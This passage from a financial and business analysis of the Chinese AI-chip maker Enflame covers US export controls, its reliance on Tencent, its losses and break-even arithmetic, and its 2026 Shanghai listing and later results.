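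These restrictions apply to products, so they would cover Enflame even if it were on no US list. The Entity List applies to specific companies and is harsher, because a listed company can need a licence for almost any American technology. The US added Biren and Moore Threads to it in October 2023, but not Enflame. Enflame said it could still buy freely for its main product, which suggests that it was still off the list in April 2026.

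Washington has since become more willing to license some chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) expects this to bring stricter enforcement against unlicensed trade. The change could be bad for Enflame, because licences for finished foreign chips help its competitors without helping it get the wafers it needs.

### Moving production to China

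Enflame has responded by ordering early, holding stock and paying in advance. Its advance payments to suppliers tripled during 2025, from 128 million to 388 million yuan, partly for production capacity for the S60 and partly for the L600's wafers and memory. It is working with Chinese manufacturers on later products and has reserved some of their capacity. Enflame says it eventually aims to have a range of chips made entirely through a Chinese supply chain.

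Enflame will spend part of the money from its listing on designing chips for Chinese manufacturing processes. It also plans to develop its own versions of circuits that chip designers often license, including a small controller based on RISC-V, a free alternative to Arm's instruction set. Enflame classes this work as pure research, separate from its fifth- and sixth-generation products, which suggests a fully Chinese chip is still some way off.

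In its answers to the exchange, Enflame is inconsistent about how secure its supply chain already is. When listing its competitive strengths, it says that it controls its supply chain and has several options for manufacturing, packaging and testing. Elsewhere it says that it depends on foreign suppliers for some key materials and services, and that Chinese suppliers still need to improve their technology and yields. The second account is more believable, because admitting these weaknesses could hurt Enflame's chances of approval.

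Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Enflame pays for the whole wafer, so if only half the dies work, each good one costs twice as much as it would at a perfect yield. A low yield also gives Enflame fewer chips from whatever capacity it has reserved. The extra cost would hurt a company that sells inexpensive inference cards more than one that sells expensive training cards, because the profit on each inference card is smaller.

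Using a Chinese foundry would not put Enflame entirely beyond US rules either. Covington describes 2025 guidance that targets Chinese-designed chips above the speed threshold, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. The guidance relies on a rule that bars many dealings in goods linked to an export violation, which could include chips that a Chinese foundry made with American equipment. Whether this applies to the L600 depends on its computing speed and its foundry, and Enflame has published neither.

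## Tencent as customer and owner, and the stock market listing

Tencent bought about 830 million yuan of Enflame's products in 2025, eight times as much as in 2023. Sales to everyone else rose from about 200 million yuan in 2023 to 450 million in 2024, then fell to 160 million in 2025.

### What Tencent runs on Enflame cards

Tencent and Enflame began working together in 2019, when Enflame had only its first chip. Tencent started using Enflame's chips on a large scale with the second generation. Zhao put Tencent's total at about 30,000 of those chips, according to *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies* (Chi, 2026). A few dozen Tencent services ran on them, including those that turned WeChat voice messages into text and wrote the minutes of Tencent Meeting video calls.

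Enflame says the S60 suits several hundred uses. It handles the older jobs as well as recommendations and smaller language models. Some cards serve outside companies that rent computing power from Tencent's cloud business. Enflame doesn't say how many cards each service uses. It mentions the chatbot Yuanbao only as one of the products in which Tencent uses AI, so it is unclear how much Yuanbao depends on Enflame.

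Tencent takes five to six months on average to test Enflame's products. Buyers outside the internet industry took between one and six months. With large internet companies, engineers first check the hardware and then match AI models to it. The customer then orders a small batch and runs a limited part of its live traffic on a cluster. Long tests protect Enflame's place at Tencent, because a rival would have to pass them too, but they also slow its search for other customers.

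Tencent has also started buying Enflame's next generation of hardware, the L600. In 2025 it bought about 5 million yuan's worth through server makers. These were engineering samples, which Enflame sold at a loss.

### From AVAP to direct sales

Before 2025, Tencent bought Enflame's cards indirectly, under an arrangement called AVAP. The two companies agreed on the model, price and quantity, and a server maker chosen by Tencent then bought the cards from Enflame, built them into servers and sold the servers to Tencent.

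In 2025 Tencent bought 768 million yuan of cards directly and only about 60 million through AVAP. Enflame now ships the cards to Tencent's warehouse or to a server maker, and Tencent pays Enflame directly. Enflame handles set-up and repairs for both direct and AVAP sales. It says the switch to direct sales simplifies deliveries and payments. The switch probably also brings the money in sooner, because AVAP buyers have 60 to 90 days to pay after accepting the goods and receiving an invoice, whereas "Customer Z", which by elimination must be Tencent, has 45.

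Tencent seems to pay less than other buyers. Enflame's gross margin on direct sales to Tencent was 34% in 2025, compared with 38% on the S60s it sold through its main AVAP server maker in 2024. Another server maker bought 12 million yuan of S60s in 2025 for customers other than Tencent, and Enflame's margin on those was 43%. If the cards cost the same to make, that buyer paid about 16% more per card than Tencent did when buying directly.

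### Three figures for Tencent's share

Tencent accounted for 33.34% of Enflame's revenue in 2023, 37.77% in 2024 and 83.79% in 2025. The first version of the listing application gives a lower figure for 2025, and *被腾讯推上牌桌，燧原科技还得过量产大考* (李, 2026), a commentary on the company, gives another.

| Tencent's share | Period | Purchases counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.84% | January to September 2025 | Direct and AVAP | Reported revenue |
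| 74.9% | All of 2025 | Direct only | Revenue with returned goods added back |
| 83.79% | All of 2025 | Direct and AVAP | Reported revenue |

The figures agree after adjustment for these differences. Revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was about 540 million yuan, and 71.84% of that is 388 million. Internet customers accounted for another 442 million in the fourth quarter, or 98% of that quarter's sales. The total is 830 million, or 83.79% of the year's 990 million.

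Li does not explain the 74.9%, but it equals the 768 million of direct sales divided by 1,026 million, which is the year's revenue plus 35 million of returns. The 83.79% is the best measure of dependence because Tencent also decides on the AVAP purchases.

### Could Enflame manage without Tencent?

Enflame's 2025 sales to customers other than Tencent would have covered less than six weeks of its operating costs, even if the cards had cost nothing to make. That makes it hard to believe what Enflame told the exchange, that losing Tencent would not seriously disrupt its business.

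Enflame also depends on Tencent far more than Tencent depends on it. The broker Bernstein expects Tencent to spend $11 billion on AI-related investment in 2026. Enflame's sales to Tencent in 2025 were about $120 million, roughly 1% of that.

The exchange asked whether exclusivity clauses or minimum purchases in Enflame's contracts with Tencent limited its independence. Enflame replied that the contracts contain neither. This supports its case for independence, but the lack of a minimum is bad for investors worried about falling orders, because Tencent can buy less. A sales contract with a Tencent subsidiary that runs into 2027 gives Enflame some protection.

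Enflame also compares itself with Cambricon, where one unnamed customer accounted for about 80% of revenue in 2024 and 96% in the first quarter of 2025. Cambricon made a profit of 2.06 billion yuan in 2025 after years of losses, so a chip company can become profitable while relying heavily on one buyer. But the comparison doesn't make Tencent any more likely to keep buying from Enflame.

Tencent's shortage of alternatives provides better support. Enflame says Tencent needs more AI chips than most Chinese suppliers can deliver, and that US restrictions make foreign supply unreliable. But a few other Chinese companies already sell to Tencent, and they will probably be able to supply more over time.

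张 (2026), in *除了腾讯，还有谁愿意为燧原科技买单？* ("Who besides Tencent will pay for Enflame?"), doubts that other large buyers will appear, because Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei all have their own chips. The remaining candidates are smaller internet companies such as Meituan and Kuaishou, telecom operators, banks and energy companies, and many of these lack the engineers to adapt their software. The argument is mostly sound, but companies with their own chips can still buy from others. Baidu was one of Moore Threads' five largest customers in 2023, although it may have been buying graphics chips.

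In April 2026, Enflame said one large internet company had placed a small order and was testing a cluster, and a second was negotiating a bulk order. Several more had passed the hardware tests. By the listing in September, three potential internet customers had matched the L600 to their hardware. 虎嗅网's *燧原科技登陆科创板，上市首日大涨188%，市值超1700亿元* (2026) reported that Enflame expected small deliveries by year-end. Zhao expected large deliveries in 2027.

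The large orders were still not public by early December. On 23 November, Zhao still described other internet companies as customers Enflame was pursuing, and he expected Tencent's share of sales to stay high for some time.

### Computing centres and the Qingyang cluster

Most of Enflame's other revenue has come from computing centres that local governments and state-backed companies build. Many are part of a national programme launched in 2022 to move data processing to China's inland regions. An unnamed competitor, probably Huawei, dominates this market.

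Enflame's best-known project of this kind is a cluster of 10,000 S60 cards for inference. In its answers to the exchange, Enflame says the cluster is in "City A" and calls it the first of its size in western China to use Chinese chips. City A is almost certainly Qingyang, in Gansu province, where Enflame has a subsidiary.

The cluster brought in 233 million yuan in 2024, or about 23,300 yuan per card. That is roughly the price of an S60 plus an eighth of a server, so Enflame's figure for the cluster's size is plausible. The gross margin was only 18% because Enflame offered a discount to win such a prominent project. An earlier phase in the same city, which used second-generation cards, had a margin of 3%.

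Two other centres sent equipment back:

- "City E" bought 78 million yuan of S60 racks in 2024 but was slow to pay. In 2025 it agreed to return 35 million yuan's worth, and the racks arrived in February 2026.
- "City D" swapped 12 million yuan of second-generation racks for third-generation ones because it needed to run large language models.

Enflame says neither return was due to faulty products. It deducted both from revenue.

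Repeat orders are rare. A centre buys its equipment once, uses it for several years and may never expand. Of the centres Enflame supplied between 2023 and 2025, only the one in City A led to a second sale, to a different buyer in the same city. In City B, Enflame has signed an agreement with the parent company of the centre's owner to develop another project, but has not yet received an order.

Enflame's revenue from customers other than Tencent was only 160 million yuan in 2025, and 145 million of that came from the Chengdu cluster. Enflame had won that contract in 2022 but could record the revenue only when the customer accepted the finished system, so the 2025 total overstates how much new business it was winning. It has since signed a framework contract with a large telecom operator.

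### Three years of losses

The figures below are in millions of yuan.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 301 | 722 | 990 |
| Gross profit | 69 | 222 | 316 |
| Research and development | 1,229 | 1,312 | 1,135 |
| Sales and administration | 269 | 353 | 313 |
| Net loss | 1,665 | 1,510 | 1,164 |
| Cash used in operations | 1,209 | 1,798 | 965 |

Enflame's loss fell by 346 million yuan in 2025. Lower spending on research, sales and administration contributed 217 million of that, and higher gross profit contributed 94 million. Enflame attributes its shrinking losses to rising revenue and gross profit, which explain only part of the 2025 improvement.

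A simple calculation shows how much Enflame would have to sell to break even. Research, sales and administration cost 1.45 billion yuan in 2025, and 31.9% of each yuan of revenue was left after the cost of the products:

break-even revenue = 1.45 billion ÷ 0.319 ≈ 4.5 billion yuan

That break-even figure was more than four times Enflame's actual revenue. The company also expected to spend more in 2026 than in any of the previous three years, which would raise the figure further. Even matching its 2024 spending, the highest of the three, would raise break-even revenue to about 5.2 billion yuan.

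In April 2026, Enflame told the exchange it would roughly break even that year if revenue and margins matched its central forecast, and otherwise probably in 2027. It did not publish the revenue or margins it assumed.

### The listing

Companies that want to list in China first go through a preparation period with a sponsoring bank. Enflame registered its preparation in August 2024 and restarted it in late 2025. The exchange accepted the formal application on 22 January 2026 and sent its questions on 11 February, and Enflame answered in April.

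The listing committee approved the application on 15 June, as 第一财经's *燧原科技IPO过会，营收低于同行、去年超八成来自第一大股东* (2026) reported. The securities regulator registered it in July. Investors could subscribe on 2 September, according to TechNode's *AI chipmaker Enflame sets Sept. 2 IPO subscription date* (2026), and trading began on 11 September.

Enflame sold 43.04 million new shares at 142.18 yuan each and raised 6.12 billion yuan. The price valued the company at 61.19 billion yuan, more than three times what investors had paid in private trades in mid-2025. The shares opened at 410 yuan on the first day. China Money Network's *Enflame Technology Goes Public on Shanghai Stock Exchange Amid China's Semiconductor Push* (2026) reports that they closed at 397 yuan, up 179% from the offer price.

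At that price Enflame was worth about 171 billion yuan, or more than 170 times its 2025 revenue. The new shares made up only 10% of the company, the minimum in its draft prospectus, and existing shareholders sold none of theirs in the offering. Trading in a small part of the company therefore set the first-day price.

Tencent's stake fell to 17.95%, according to 中财网's *燧原科技深度绑定腾讯 AI芯片放量在即* (2026), a digest of broker research. Some press reports give 18.23%, which apparently includes an affiliated investor. At the first-day close, the 17.95% was worth about 31 billion yuan. 张 puts Tencent's total investment at a little over 2 billion. Tencent therefore has a strong financial reason to help Enflame succeed, so it is less likely to end its orders suddenly. For the same reason, its orders are weaker evidence that Enflame's cards would win against competitors' on merit.

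Enflame had planned to raise 6 billion yuan for three projects. Two are to develop and produce its fifth- and sixth-generation chips. The third is joint hardware and software work with other Chinese companies, including a chip for Chinese factories and clusters of more than 10,000 cards.

### Results since the listing

Enflame lost 754 million yuan on revenue of 2.33 billion yuan in January to September 2026. Revenue was more than four times that of a year earlier, but near the bottom of the company's forecast of 2.3 to 3.0 billion. The third quarter was much better than the first half, with revenue of 1.21 billion and a loss of 122 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *燧原科技：第三季度净利润亏损1.22亿元*. These sales required far more chips than Enflame had in stock at the end of 2025, so it must have received new wafers.

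At its third-quarter pace, Enflame's revenue would be about 4.8 billion yuan a year. That exceeds the break-even figure based on 2025 costs, but Enflame still lost money because its costs have grown. Its gross margin for the nine months was 32.15%, according to 金融界's *燧原科技：若经营不受不可抗力重大影响，预计2027年合并报表盈利* (2026). At that margin, the loss implies other costs of about 2 billion yuan a year, so Enflame would need annual revenue of about 6.2 billion yuan to break even.

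Enflame would need close to 4 billion yuan of revenue in the fourth quarter to break even for the whole of 2026. On 23 November it said it expected its first profit in 2027.

Customers had paid Enflame 6.39 billion yuan in advance for goods it had not yet delivered, according to 中财网's *燧原科技-U 深度绑定腾讯 AI场景加速放量* (2026), up from about 350 million at the end of 2025. Enflame has not named the customers, but most of the money probably came from Tencent. Prepaid orders are much harder to cancel than forecast orders, so they reduce the risk of a sudden drop in sales in 2027.

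Much of that cash may already have gone to suppliers. The earlier 中财网 digest puts customers' advance payments and Enflame's prepayments to suppliers at more than 14 billion yuan combined, which would make the prepayments to suppliers about 7.6 billion. It also cites a broker's forecast of 14.7 billion yuan in revenue for 2027, more than twice what Enflame needs to break even at its current costs. Most of that growth would have to come from the L600, and the brokers expect volume sales of that chip to begin only in 2027.
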